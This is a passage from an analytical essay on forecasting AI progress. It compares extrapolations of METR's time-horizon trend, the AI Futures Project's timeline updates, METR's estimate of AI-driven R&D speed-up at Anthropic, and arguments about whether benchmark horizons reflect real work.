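| 4 months at first, each doubling 10% quicker | 1 year | November 2027 |
| 4 months at first, each doubling 10% slower | 1 year | June 2029 |
| 4 months until the end of 2026, then 7 | 1 year | September 2029 |

With a constant slope, a 10 per cent error in the doubling time moves the last crossing date by only about three months. If the trend curves, so that each doubling takes 10 per cent more or less time than the one before, that date moves by 8 to 11 months. Over the previous two years, the accelerating trend would typically have differed from a straight line by less than a tenth of a doubling, which is too little to detect with a dozen noisy scores.

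The threshold also matters less in the accelerating version. Raising it from one year to three delays the crossing by about three months instead of more than six, because the later doublings come faster. People who disagree about curvature may therefore also disagree about whether the choice of threshold is worth debating.

The AI Futures Project has since moved away from the horizon, partly for this reason. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it's unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They add that people disagree strongly about whether the trend is faster than exponential as a function of effective compute, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. The threshold for this measure is also uncertain, though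 easier to interpret, and extrapolating to it still requires an assumption about the trend's shape.

### Several forms side by side

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) presents several extrapolations together to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

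| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Linear trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, given a 1.7-fold AI speed-up today | February 2027 |

Showing the results side by side is much better than reporting one curve with a narrow interval, but the range of about a year and a half is still not a confidence band. The methods share much of their evidence, and none of the trend extrapolations includes the further acceleration that automation might cause, so the results could all be wrong in the same direction.

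The 1.7-fold figure comes from METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check the shape of the trend that most influenced the new forecasts.

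In the August forecasts, made less than three months before the update, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Either an unlikely event happened, METR's estimate is too high, or the model had the wrong shape. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts a great deal and looked for errors in the model, but reached no strong conclusions about what had gone wrong.

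### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd (October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Most forecasters had expected METR's 80 per cent horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that length in April. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old slope and the new one.

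A constant-slope forecast would make this kind of error if the trend had steepened. But the errors don't show whether the slope changed once or is still increasing, and they aren't independent, because many forecasters relied on the same history.

A single high result is also weak evidence about whether an interval was good. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50 per cent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative, since Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The work-week figure reported in November is close to her 80th percentile, and outcomes should exceed the 80th percentile one time in five.

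### Whether the benchmark measures real work

A trend can follow a straight line and still measure the wrong thing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent success, he finds that the benchmark horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best models of September 2026, he estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an OpenAI figure of about 12 minutes.

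Naam converted the benchmark horizons from a different capability index, and the conversion may inflate the gap. In October, Todd thought METR's 80 per cent horizon was on track to reach about 6 hours by the end of the year. Using 6 hours instead of 26.7 would reduce the ratio from 133 to about 30, which is still large.

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR says that real jobs are messier. Its November update added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

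Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, so whether progress looks exponential depends on the vertical axis. A forecaster can still predict when a model will reach a given score on a given test. But the predicted date can depend on which axis the forecaster uses to extend the trend in a straight line, because a straight line on one axis can be a curve on another.

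Todd and Naam can both be right. If benchmark horizons are always 33 times as long as real-work horizons, both double at the same rate, and with a doubling time of four months, real work is about 20 months behind. Some of Todd's evidence also comes from outside benchmarks. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion in July 2026, whereas superforecasters had expected $90 billion at the end of the year.

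Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. That would mean a lower slope for real work, but four months is a very short period for estimating a slope. If the errors in the log horizon at each end were independent, with a standard error of 0.3 doublings, the growth rate would have a standard error of about 1.3 doublings a year, compared with a growth rate of 1.7 doublings a year in METR's original trend, which had a seven-month doubling time.
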